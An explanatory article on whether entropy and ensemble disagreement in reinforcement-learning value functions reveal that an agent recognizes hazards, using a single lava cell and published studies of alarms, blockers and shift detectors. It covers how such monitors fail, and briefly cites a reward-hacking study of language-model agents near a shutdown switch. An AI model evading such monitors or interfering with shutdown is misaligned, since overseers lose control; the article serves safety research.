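# Does value-function uncertainty show whether an agent recognizes danger?

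## Uncertainty signals and hazard recognition, explained with one lava cell

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. A designer decides which outcomes add reward and which subtract it. As the agent acts, a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Researchers have applied the method to video games, robots, cars and treatment decisions in intensive care. Some outcomes in each of these are harmful, and a trained agent mostly avoids the harmful outcomes it encountered in training.

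Such a record has two possible explanations. The agent may have learned that the harmful thing is harmful, or it may have learned a routine that happens to miss it. As long as the harmful thing stays in the same place, nobody can tell which explanation is right by watching the agent.

*Hazard recognition* means that an agent's estimates and behavior respond to the harmful feature itself, so they change correctly when someone moves the hazard. *Memorized actions* are correct in training situations but don't depend on the agent representing why the alternatives are harmful.

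Uncertainty might distinguish an agent that recognizes danger from one that only repeats a safe route. The second agent has little experience of the cells beside its route, so its estimates there should be uncertain. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports that standard agents ran into lava after the lava had shifted by one cell, and lists better uncertainty estimates among the possible remedies. Two signals are common because they are easy to compute. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices across actions, and ensemble disagreement measures how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ. An example with a single lava cell is enough to work out on paper much of what each signal can reveal.

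### One cell and two moves

The agent stands on a floor cell with lava to its left. The cell to its right is also floor, and the goal is one cell further right. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, here its position on the map. An *action* is a move it can make, here left or right. Stepping into the lava gives a reward of −1 and ends the *episode*, which is one run from start to finish. Stepping right gives no immediate reward, but a second step right reaches the goal and gives a reward of 1.

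The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, often as a probability for each action. A *value function* is an estimate of the total future reward from a state, written V(s), or from taking an action in a state, written Q(s, a). Later rewards count for less than immediate ones: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, here 0.9. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together, and Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to define Q:

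Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Q at the next step)

The episode ends at the lava, so Q(left) is −1, while Q(right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent with both values goes right.

An agent doesn't start with these numbers. A neural network estimates them, and training moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for what came next. A plain deep Q-network, the standard design, outputs one number per action and, as Charpentier and colleagues point out, no measure of uncertainty. Its output has the same format for a move the agent has made ten thousand times as for one it has never made.

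Three agents have finished training in this corridor. Each goes right with probability 0.999 and left with probability 0.001, so they would look identical and careful to an observer.

*Policy entropy* is zero when a policy always picks one action and grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. To compute it, multiply each action's probability by its natural logarithm, add the results and flip the sign:

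H = −(0.999 × ln 0.999 + 0.001 × ln 0.001) = 0.0010 + 0.0069 = 0.0079 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Choosing between left and right by tossing a fair coin would give an entropy of 0.693 nats, so 0.0079 is very low. The entropy is the same for all three agents because it depends only on the action probabilities, so we can't use it to tell what each agent has learned about lava.

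### Five estimates of the step not taken

Researchers commonly estimate the uncertainty of a value by training an ensemble. Charpentier and colleagues describe training several networks independently, giving each the same state and action, and using the average of their outputs as the value estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. This spread, usually the standard deviation, is called *ensemble disagreement*. The networks start from different random weights, but training brings their outputs closer together where experience is plentiful. Where experience is thin, the networks have to extrapolate, and researchers hope they do so differently.

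Suppose each of the three agents has an ensemble of five networks. Every agent has stepped right thousands of times, so all fifteen networks estimate Q(right) to within about 0.01 of 0.9. Disagreement about the chosen action is therefore too small to distinguish the agents. Their ensembles differ in their estimates for the step left.

| Agent | Five estimates of Q(left) | Mean | Disagreement | Mean minus 2 × disagreement |
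|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | −0.98, −1.00, −1.01, −0.99, −1.02 | −1.00 | 0.014 | −1.03 |
| Memorizing | 0.5, −0.4, 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.72 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.69 |

The informed agent fell into the lava many times during training. The memorizing agent learned the correct route early and rarely tried anything else, so its five networks' estimates for the lava are guesses. The confidently wrong agent encountered orange cells on other maps, where they were harmless shortcuts worth about 0.70, so all five of its networks assign that value to the lava too.

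The memorizing agent's disagreement is about thirty times the informed agent's, which makes that agent easy to detect. This is an advantage over entropy, but only if the monitor computes disagreement for the move the agent is not going to make. A monitor that logs uncertainty only for executed actions would show no problem with any of the three agents. Neither would one that logs V, the average of an agent's Q values weighted by its action probabilities. V is 0.898 for the informed agent, 0.899 for the memorizing agent and 0.900 for the confidently wrong one. These values are nearly equal because a move with probability 0.001 barely affects the average.

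The informed agent's disagreement is 0.014 and the confidently wrong agent's is 0.006, both negligible. Ranking the three agents by disagreement would therefore make the confidently wrong agent look the most trustworthy, even though it values lava at 0.70.

Five networks may all agree on a wrong value, and some of the clearest statements of this problem come from outside reinforcement learning. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. Disagreement flags an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond differently to it, and someone has to check that they do. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026), on medical images, adds that members might not respond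 differently, because those with the same architecture share its built-in biases and may fail together.

Charpentier and colleagues found a similar problem with Q-networks. They trained agents on three simple control tasks, then replaced the agents' observations with pure random noise, an extremely unfamiliar input. Ensembles distinguished the noise from the real task poorly. Two other designs, whose uncertainty provably grows with distance from the training data, did much better. The ensembles' uncertainty about the training task also failed to shrink with training, which is a basic requirement for an uncertainty estimate.

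A common way to use an ensemble is to compute a *lower confidence bound*, which is the mean estimate minus a multiple of the disagreement. The last column of the table uses a multiple of two. Using this bound doesn't change any agent's choice in the corridor as described, because every agent already values left below 0.9. It can matter if a wall blocks the right and the agent must choose between stepping left and standing still, which is worth 0. The memorizing agent would then step into the lava if it acted on its mean of 0.16, but would stand still if it acted on its lower bound of −0.72. With either value, the informed agent stands still, while the confidently wrong agent steps into the lava because its mean of 0.70 and its lower bound of 0.69 are both above 0.

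The lower bound kept the memorizing agent away from lava it had never experienced, which is useful. (Pessimism, a training principle in offline reinforcement learning, is based on the same idea. Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recorded experience with no new trials.) But the calculation used no information about lava. If the cell on the left had held a second goal and the five networks had guessed the same five numbers, the agent would have avoided that cell too. Someone who saw only the agent's behavior might well think it had recognized a hazard.

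The three agents have the same entropy because the example assigned them the same action probabilities, but many agents derive these probabilities from Q. A softmax policy sets the odds of right over left to e^((Q(right) − Q(left))/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the policy favors the action with the higher Q. If all three agents had a temperature of 0.275, the informed agent's entropy would still be 0.0079 nats, but the memorizing agent's would be 0.24 and the confidently wrong agent's 0.63.

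Entropy now ranks the agents in the right order, but only because it rises as the two values get closer together. A harmless side room that was truly worth 0.70 would also produce 0.63 nats. A finished agent's entropy also depends partly on how its designers trained it. Leike and colleagues found that A2C, an agent that learns its action probabilities directly, was so sensitive to the weight on entropy during training that they tuned this weight separately for each environment. In several cases they lowered it over 500,000 steps to get a less random policy.

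### Bad luck and missing knowledge

Disagreement among networks is meant to measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and could be reduced with more data. It is not meant to measure *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data there is. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, explain the distinction in terms of the return, the total reward an agent collects in a run. The return varies by chance from run to run. A value function gives the average return, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that average.

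Suppose the corridor floor is icy, so that a step to the right now slides back into the lava one time in twenty. The return from stepping right is 0.9 in 95% of runs and −1 in the rest, which gives an average of 0.805 and a standard deviation of 0.41. After enough practice, all five networks output 0.805, so their disagreement is close to zero even though every attempt still carries a 5% chance of a fall. The spread of 0.41 is nearly as large as the memorizing agent's 0.44, but it comes from a danger the agent has measured well rather than from a lack of information about the cell. To capture this spread, an agent has to learn the whole distribution of returns, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning.

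Policy entropy is neither kind of uncertainty. An agent that knows two routes are equally good may choose between them at random, so its policy has high entropy even though it has nothing left to learn.

The split between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that a richer model may find structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. For example, if a cell floods with lava on every third step, the flooding looks random to a network that receives only the current picture, but a network that also receives a clock can predict it exactly.

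Even "epistemic" has rival definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case in which evidence has ruled out all but two explanations, which make definite but contradictory predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many explanations remain. For an agent one step from a cell that holds either lava or treasure, the disagreement measure seems more useful, though that is a judgment based on the measure's purpose, not on the definition of "epistemic".

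In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the meanings researchers give them. They start from a decision and the losses it can lead to, and measure uncertainty as the loss an agent expects, by its own beliefs, if it acts as well as those beliefs allow. With squared error, this expected loss is the variance. With the logarithmic loss common in probability forecasting, it is entropy. Two people with different decisions to make should therefore not expect one measure to serve both. And since the agent's beliefs may not match reality, it can have low uncertainty and still be wrong.

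*BCPPO* (2026) uses disagreement among networks that estimate future harm, rather than future reward, only to mark predictions that call for caution. The networks may disagree because they have little data or because training is unstable, and neither proves that an action is unsafe.

### Familiar is not the same as safe

*Novelty* is how much a state or action differs from the training data. At its best, ensemble disagreement tracks novelty. Danger is a separate property, so a state or action can be novel and dangerous, novel and safe, familiar and dangerous, or familiar and safe.

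| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Floor the agent has crossed many times. Low disagreement, no alarm, no harm done. | Lava the agent has fallen into many times. Low disagreement, so an alarm that relies on it stays off. |
| Unfamiliar | A harmless cell in a new color. Usually high disagreement: a false alarm. | Lava of a kind the agent never met. Usually high disagreement: a correct alarm, but one that the newness alone set off. |

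An alarm based on disagreement classifies two of the four cells correctly. The familiar, dangerous cell does not harm the informed agent, because the mean of −1.00 already keeps the agent away. Treating disagreement itself as the measure of risk is what causes problems.

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that crossed a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with 32 laser beams. At each step, a planner compared 50 candidate sequences of moves and chose the best-scoring one. The risk penalty came from disagreement among networks trained to predict the robot's next state, not Q values. The robot collided in 26% of runs without the penalty, 30% with a moderate penalty and 34% with a heavy one. Each figure comes from 200 runs and has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so the evidence that the penalty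 increased collisions is weaker than the evidence that it didn't reduce them.

Across about 50,000 states, disagreement had a correlation of only 0.108 with closeness to an obstacle. The breakdown by region explains the failure. The correlation was 0.04 on open floor, 0.21 near fixed obstacles, and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Once a moving obstacle was in view, its path was easy to predict, so the networks agreed about it, though it could still be in the robot's way. Such obstacles belong in the familiar and dangerous cell of the table. By steering away from disagreement, the planner moved the robot out of open areas with sparse data and toward narrow passages it could predict well.

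Wang limits the finding to worlds that the agent sees only in part and where harm begins at a sharp boundary, and acknowledges that such penalties behave more sensibly when the agent sees everything and conditions change smoothly.

An agent that avoids unfamiliar but safe cells misses opportunities. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns negative value to all novelty because novelty is a cue to danger. That is defensible where one mistake is fatal. But according to the paper, an agent in an unknown environment needs further assumptions about how that environment works to tell new opportunities from new dangers.

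### Moving the lava

The numbers so far don't show whether an agent recognizes a hazard, even for the informed agent. Its value of −1.00 is accurate and well supported, but it may be the value of stepping into lava or the value of stepping left from this particular cell. In the training corridor those are the same event, so no amount of extra training there will distinguish them.

Moving the lava tests whether an agent recognizes it. After training, an experimenter freezes the agent, moves the lava, leaves everything else as it was, and records the agent's actions and its value estimates at the old and new places. In the corridor, the simplest version swaps the two sides, so the lava is on the right and the goal is beyond the left. An agent that recognizes lava should now estimate about −1 for right and 0.9 for left, and go left. If the informed agent's knowledge is tied to the place, it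 will keep its old estimates and walk into the lava, as the memorizing agent does, with its five networks still in close agreement.

The confidently wrong agent values orange cells at 0.70 wherever they are. After the swap, it values the lava on its right at 0.70 and the route to the goal at 0.9, so it goes left and survives. Its actions pass the test even though its estimate for lava is still wrongly positive, and it will step into the lava once a wall blocks the way to the goal. The definition of hazard recognition therefore covers both estimates and behavior.

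Moving a harmless object as well makes the test sharper, because any change to the picture is a novelty. If the value drops after every change, the drop is a response to change in general rather than to the lava. It also helps to move the lava more than once, and by more than one cell.

The lava world of Leike and colleagues shows why that last precaution is needed. It is an early version of this kind of test, and later researchers have reused it. The map is a small grid with a lake of lava and a bridge of safe floor. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. On the test map, which the agent has never seen, the bridge is one cell higher or lower. This is a small case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets.

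The paper describes two ways an agent can succeed. It can sense the lava and react to it, or it can take a path that stays as far as possible from the lava on the training map, so that a small shift does not matter. Only the first involves recognizing danger, but an agent can survive a one-cell shift either way, so survival is weak evidence of recognition.

The agents tested in 2017 did neither. The researchers trained two standard designs, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each of 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the test map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava. Others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended, losing 100 points. The agents observed the complete grid as numbers, which included the lava's new position. Rainbow also learned a distribution of returns, but it had no mechanism for avoiding risk.

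With one training map, "lava is bad" and "those cells are bad" fit the data equally well, and nothing in the reward favors the interpretation that a human finds natural. Leike and colleagues deliberately used only one map, because an agent that had practiced on many lava maps would not need to generalize strongly to handle the test map. The failure therefore reflects the training data as much as the learning algorithms. This is a reason to vary the maps in training, but it doesn't make an agent trained without that variation any more trustworthy.

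*The Oversight Game* (2025) used a variant in which the agent had no chance to learn about lava. It trained a policy on a map of only dirt and grass, then placed lava at three points along the policy's usual paths. The frozen policy went through all three. Because the agent had never encountered lava, this doesn't show a failure to recognize a known hazard. It shows how little a fixed policy's behavior changes when its surroundings change.

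Language models already have information about lava from their training data. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four of them on a text version of the same lava world. The prompts gave the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but did not mention goals or dangers. Scores ranged from −54.67 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.54 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, against an estimated maximum of about 40. Of the four robustness tests, this was the hardest for these models, which all date from 2025 and have since been surpassed.

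GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava in its written reasoning but misjudged which column it was in, concluded that it was lined up with the gap, and moved up into the lava. An agent can therefore identify a hazard correctly and still fail a test of its actions. Smaller models trained on the lava world with reinforcement learning did succeed, but their success is weaker evidence that they recognize danger if their training maps already included the shifts.

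The same study includes the opposite case, in which a model behaved well without understanding its situation. In a world where a marked tile may switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a near-perfect safety score because it never interfered with the switch. But in its reasoning, it mistook the tile for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

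Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, describe a value function that at least partly passes this test. They trained value networks only on judgments of which of two short clips looked safer, then plotted the networks' average output for a simulated robot on three layouts with hazards in different places. The region of low value moved with the hazards each time. The rank correlations between value and distance to the nearest hazard were 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20, so value did track distance, but only loosely.

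They also repeated the calculation for the same positions with the robot's velocity set to zero, and the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.15. Much of what the networks had learned was therefore specific to moving near a hazard. That may be more useful than responding to proximity alone, since a stationary robot won't run into anything. But testing only stationary positions would have suggested that the networks had learned very little.

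### How to score a warning

Moving the lava tests what an agent has learned, but engineers often only want a number that rises before something goes wrong. Any such number becomes an alarm once someone picks a threshold. The true-alarm rate is the share of dangerous states that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that do.

An alarm can have a high true-alarm rate and a low false-alarm rate even when most of its alarms are false. If 20 of 1,000 states are dangerous, an alarm with a true-alarm rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% goes off in 18 dangerous states and 49 safe ones, so about three in four alarms are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a fall.

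A lower threshold raises both rates. Researchers use the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, to judge a signal without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen dangerous case than for a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC of a novelty signal depends heavily on where the dangers lie. Imagine that disagreement is high in every unfamiliar state, low in every familiar one, and otherwise constant. Write u_D for the share of dangerous states that are unfamiliar and u_S for the share of safe states that are unfamiliar. If ties count as half, the AUC works out at

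AUC = 0.5 + (u_D − u_S)/2

When half of the dangerous states and half of the safe ones are unfamiliar, the signal does no better than guessing. When 90% of the dangerous states and 10% of the safe ones are unfamiliar, the AUC is 0.90. The signal is the same in both cases and never responds to danger. A high AUC for disagreement may therefore mean only that the testers put the hazards in unfamiliar places.

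The definition of a "dangerous case" also needs checking. Charpentier and colleagues also report AUCs, but theirs are for telling random noise from the training task, which tests novelty and involves no hazard. Wang scored signals against actual collisions. Disagreement reached an AUC of 0.60, a small network trained on records of past collisions reached 0.97, and the measured distance to the nearest obstacle reached 1.00. When used as penalties in the planner, the collision-trained network cut collisions from 26% to 14%, and the distance measure cut them to 1%. Both had an advantage over disagreement, which receives neither collision labels nor distance measurements.

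*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches observed frequency, so events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. It applies only to probabilities. A disagreement of 0.44 is in units of reward, so someone has to convert it into a probability before checking its calibration.

A well-calibrated forecast can still rank states poorly. In the example with 20 dangerous states in 1,000, forecasting a 2% chance of danger for every state is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because it never ranks one state above another. A forecast can also rank states perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every dangerous state 51% and every safe one 50%. Wang checked whether poor calibration explained the robot's collisions and found that the models were well calibrated, but only on where the robot would be next, not on whether it would hit something.

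The AUC also doesn't measure how early a warning comes. *Lead time* is the interval between the warning and the last moment at which another action would still prevent the harm. On dry floor beside one lava cell, a warning one step ahead is enough. On ice, where the agent needs two steps to stop, the same warning is correct but comes too late to prevent the harm. The collision-trained network in Wang learned from whether the next step ended in a crash, and its output is strongest just before contact. It was useful because the planner applied it to imagined positions up to ten steps ahead. If it had been applied only to the agent's current position, it would have warned late.

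The value networks of Haroon and Fleming give a longer warning. On all nine tasks examined, the ensemble's average value fell by two to four standard deviations between the states furthest from a safety violation and those right before one. As with the informed agent's −1.00, the warning comes from the average rather than the disagreement. In places, the value rose again by up to 0.9 standard deviations as the violation drew nearer. Within a single run, the estimates varied sharply from state to state, and only their rolling average was stable. An alarm triggered by a fall in the rolling average gives fewer false alarms but less lead time.

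## Predicting falls into lava from an ensemble of value functions

*Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of whether ensemble disagreement warns of danger. The team trained agents on a limited number of maps, then tested them without further learning on maps they had never seen, to see how often they would fall into lava and whether an ensemble could prevent the falls. In a later experiment, the team also tried to predict falls.

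### Nine networks on small maps

Each map was a five-by-five grid with walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and stepping into the lava earned −1. The episode ended with a reward of 0 after fifty steps without either. The agent saw the whole map in one setting. In a harder setting, it saw only the three-by-three patch around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

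Only the arrangement changed from map to map, so the lava moved during training as well as in the test. An agent that trains on hundreds of arrangements has plenty of evidence that the danger isn't tied to particular cells, whereas Leike and colleagues trained their agents on a single map.

That evidence wasn't enough to keep a standard deep Q-network out of lava on some unseen maps, even after it had learned to play near-optimally on 1,000 training maps. It often failed this way, although it could have failed harmlessly by wandering until time ran out.

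One of several remedies Kenton and colleagues tried was an ensemble of nine Q-networks, where the agent took the action with the highest average value. In a variant, the networks voted. Averaging protects the agent when a single network overestimates the value of entering the lava. If eight networks value a step into lava at −0.9 and the ninth values it at 0.9, the average is −0.7, so the agent stays out. The team showed a real case like this, in which one of the nine networks alone would have sent the agent left into the lava.

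The disagreement in the made-up case is large, at 0.57, but the agent never uses it. Averaging and voting only improve the choice of action. If they succeed on these maps, that supports combining networks but doesn't yet show whether disagreement works as a warning.

Another remedy was a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. During training, the team stored every state-action pair with a label for whether a catastrophe followed, and afterwards they trained a separate network to predict the label. At test time, the agent checked its preferred action with this blocker. If the predicted probability of catastrophe was above 50%, the agent tried its next-best action, and if no action passed, the episode ended. The blocker comes closer to hazard recognition than the ensemble does, because it is trained only to predict harm.

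Most of these changes reduced falls, even with very few training maps, but none eliminated them. With more than 100 training maps, the agent that used the blocker solved fewer test maps than the plain Q-network, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

Falls were uncommon for every agent, and the scale of the chart showing them runs only from 0 to 9% of test maps. But an agent that ignored lava would not fall often either. On an open five-by-five grid with everything placed at random, the shortest route to the goal crosses 2.33 other cells on average, and the lava is equally likely to be in any of 23 cells, so such an agent would hit the lava on about 10% of maps. Walls lengthen the routes and leave fewer cells for the lava, so the rate on the actual maps is probably higher. An agent that gets stuck in a corner until time runs out also avoids the lava. A low fall rate on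 these maps is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognizes lava, and the differences between agents are more informative.

### Five agents and an alarm

The longer version of the study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), adds an experiment with a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game. In the original game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. A program generates the levels from numbered seeds, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels, such as ten or two hundred, and still generate as many new ones as they need.

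The team trained five agents on each of four sets, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy together with a value function V(s). Every state therefore had five value estimates, one from each agent.

Combining the agents' choices of action had helped on the grids but did not significantly reduce falls in CoinRun. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the study, suggested on its blog that this may be because a jump needs several consistent actions in a row, and an ensemble may follow one agent's plan at one step and another's at the next. Switching plans does no harm on a grid, where every move takes effect at once, but it can disrupt a jump in CoinRun because the character has momentum.

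The team then asked whether the five value functions could at least tell a human when to step in. They built an alarm from the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five estimates:

U = αμ + βσ

The coefficients α and β weight the mean and the disagreement. The AUC depends only on their signs and ratio, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the ranking of states unchanged. With α = −1 and β = 2, U is the lower confidence bound with its sign reversed, so a low bound gives a high alarm. With β = 0, the alarm uses the mean alone, and comparing the two versions shows what disagreement adds.

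The researchers ran the agents once on each of 1,000 unseen levels and scored the alarm on how well it predicted a catastrophe within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. Disagreement among the value functions improved the predictions most for agents trained on ten levels and a window of one step. It helped less with more training levels or longer windows. Every version of the alarm predicted falls much better one step ahead than ten.

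OATML computed the error bands on these results by resampling the data from the test levels. The bands therefore show how much the scores might change with other levels but not with a different set of five agents, and that variation could matter with so small an ensemble.

### Danger or ignorance

The success at ten levels has two possible explanations. The value functions may have disagreed because of the lava, or because of unfamiliar situations, in which badly prepared agents also tend to fall.

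The effect of extra training seems to favor the second reading. Agents trained on 200 levels had met lava in many more settings, so a signal that responded to lava should have become more useful, or at least stayed as useful. A novelty signal could easily become less useful. Suppose 80% of the dangerous states and 40% of the safe ones are unfamiliar after training on ten levels. By the formula for a pure novelty signal, disagreement alone would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.70. If the shares after 200 levels are 30% and 10%, the AUC falls to 0.60, because most of the remaining falls happen in familiar places.

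Those shares are invented, though, and the experiment measured only what disagreement added to the mean. With more training levels, the mean itself may have become a better predictor of falls, so disagreement could have added less even if it was as informative on its own as before.

A jump takes about five steps to land, and the character can't change direction in mid-air, so one step before an agent lands in lava, its fall is certain. If all five value functions recognized the danger, they would all be low, so their mean would set off the alarm and their disagreement would be small. Disagreement can help predict the fall at that point only if some of the five still assign a high value to an agent that is about to die.

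For example, suppose three networks give 0.1 and two give 0.8. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.34. On a safe stretch far from the coin, all five networks might give 0.38. The mean can't separate these two states but the disagreement can. So σ was probably useful because part of the ensemble had failed to recognize the hazard and part had succeeded. If all five had failed in the same way, σ would have stayed low. (The argument covers jumps. An agent that walks off a ledge may still have a choice one step earlier.)

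The networks can also disagree strongly near a hazard they know well. The value of a state drops sharply at the last point from which a jump still clears the lava, and networks that place this point slightly differently will disagree about the states around it. This would support the danger reading, but such disagreement should peak around take-off, about five steps before the landing, and σ added less in the longer windows, which include take-off.

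### A warning in mid-air

The five-step jump also limits how useful a warning can be, because OATML intended a human to take over when the alarm goes off. When a fall ends a five-step jump, every state in the one-step and three-step windows is in mid-air, where the human can do no more than the agent could. The five-step window reaches back roughly to take-off. In the ten-step window, about half of the states counted as dangerous come after take-off, so even a perfect score would include many alarms that came too late.

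A takeover would therefore be least useful in the setting where disagreement helped most, unless the supervisor can stop the game. A fairer score would count an alarm as correct only if it came while the agent could still avoid the fall.

The blocker on the grids has the same limitation, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged. It can stop an action that leads straight into danger, which was enough on the grids, but it can't stop one that makes a catastrophe inevitable many steps later.

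### Ensembles and dropout on unfamiliar maps

Another early study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), left out hazards and tested whether value uncertainty could detect unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained Q-networks on two tasks. In one, the agent started on the left of a two-room grid and had to reach a goal on the right. In the other, the game LunarLander, it had to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. After training, the researchers moved the start and the goal, or the pad, further and further from their training positions.

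They compared two ways of measuring uncertainty. The first was an ensemble of ten outputs that share most of one network. In some versions each output learned from a different random selection of the data, and in others each output also had a fixed random function added to it, to keep the outputs from becoming too similar. The second was dropout, which switches off random units in a network. Leaving dropout on after training and running the same input 40 or 80 times gives a spread of answers from a single network. (Kenton and colleagues also tested dropout, but only as a way to make a network generalize better.)

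An alarm went off when uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above its training average. The researchers scored the alarm with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unfamiliar samples that set one off. A perfect alarm scores 1.

| Uncertainty from | Grid, F1 | LunarLander, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

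The ensembles did better the further the task moved from training, while the dropout scores followed no clear pattern. To signal novelty, uncertainty has to differ between familiar and unfamiliar grids. The gap between uncertainty about the training grid and about the most altered grid grew during training with the ensemble, but not with dropout. Sedlmeier and colleagues suspect that the dropout answers are too alike, because they all come from one network.

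The lowest ensemble score, 0.674, is only slightly above the 0.667 that an always-on alarm would score if half the samples are unfamiliar. The labels partly explain the low score. The mildest change shifted the five-column ranges for the start and the goal by one column each, so four of the five columns in each range had appeared in training. If the positions are independent, 64% of the episodes labeled "unfamiliar" began with start and goal columns that the agent could have met before. On the grid that gave the highest score, neither range overlapped with training.

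On the altered grids, the agent's reward fell as the ensemble's uncertainty rose. Moving the start and the goal caused both changes, and the grid contained nothing harmful, so the rise in uncertainty was not necessarily a warning of failure. The researchers acknowledge that they still need a way to distinguish situations the agent met in training from new ones where it successfully applies what it learned. An agent that recognizes lava in a new place is successfully applying what it learned, but high disagreement among the value functions would be treated as evidence that it does not recognize the danger.

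### Taking data away on purpose

Neither study varied an agent's ignorance while holding the danger fixed. *BCPPO*, the 2026 method with networks that predict future harm, comes close in one experiment. It left 15 trained policies unchanged and trained new ensembles to predict costs along the paths those policies took. Some ensembles learned from data that excluded the fifth with the largest observations, and others learned from a random sample of the same size.

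Removing the region from the training data raised the AUC for identifying it by ensemble disagreement from 0.585 to 0.753. Removing a region chosen along a random direction raised the AUC from 0.571 to 0.670. To test whether any difficulty in learning would have the same effect, the researchers also added random noise to the comparison ensembles' training targets. The ensembles with missing data still scored higher, by 0.126 and 0.110. The policies and costs were identical throughout, so missing experience alone can raise disagreement.

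In the same study, before any data were removed, disagreement identified the costliest states with an average AUC of 0.868. This result is consistent with the danger reading, but a novelty signal would also do well on this test because the costly states were rare. The designers defined a state as costly when the numbers in the agent's observation were large overall, and such states made up only 1.4% of the 223,607 recorded steps. Only seven of the 15 policies spent some but not all of their time in these states, so the average is based on few cases.

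Disagreement did no better than chance at finding the worst predictions. Its AUC for the largest tenth of prediction errors was 0.520. This may seem odd, since researchers often treat the spread of an ensemble as a measure of its error. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which uses the variance of several value networks to flag unfamiliar conditions, presents a mathematical argument that this variance equals the squared prediction error. For any ensemble with mean μ and disagreement σ, and a true value Q, the exact relation is

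average of (Qᵢ − Q)² = σ² + (μ − Q)²

The variance equals the average squared error only if the mean is correct. Any error that all the networks share is in the last term, which nobody can compute without the true value. For the confidently wrong agent in the corridor, σ² is about 0.00004 and the last term is 2.89.

In reinforcement learning, the networks are likely to share errors because they often learn from the same targets, which are also estimates. But when *BCPPO* trained ensembles on the costs that actually followed, removing the data with the largest observations made disagreement a better guide to error. The safe-randomization paper cautions that variance alone can't separate chance from a real change in conditions.

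### Benchmarks of shift detection

Later benchmarks test many kinds of change, not only the new layouts that Kenton and Sedlmeier tested. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) again used LunarLander, with a Q-network that had mastered the game. They introduced nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine and gradually drifting physics, a third of the way into an episode. Eight detectors then scored every step. The benchmark's ensemble predicts the next state instead of a value, so its results apply to value functions only by analogy.

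| Detector | Average AUC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of next-state predictions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Running total of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The best and third-best detectors in the table both rely on several networks that predict the next state. Disagreement measures how much the predictions differ from one another, and error measures how much they differ from the actual next state. If all the networks make the same mistake, only the error reveals it. But the error can be computed only after the agent has taken the step, which is too late if the step leads into lava.

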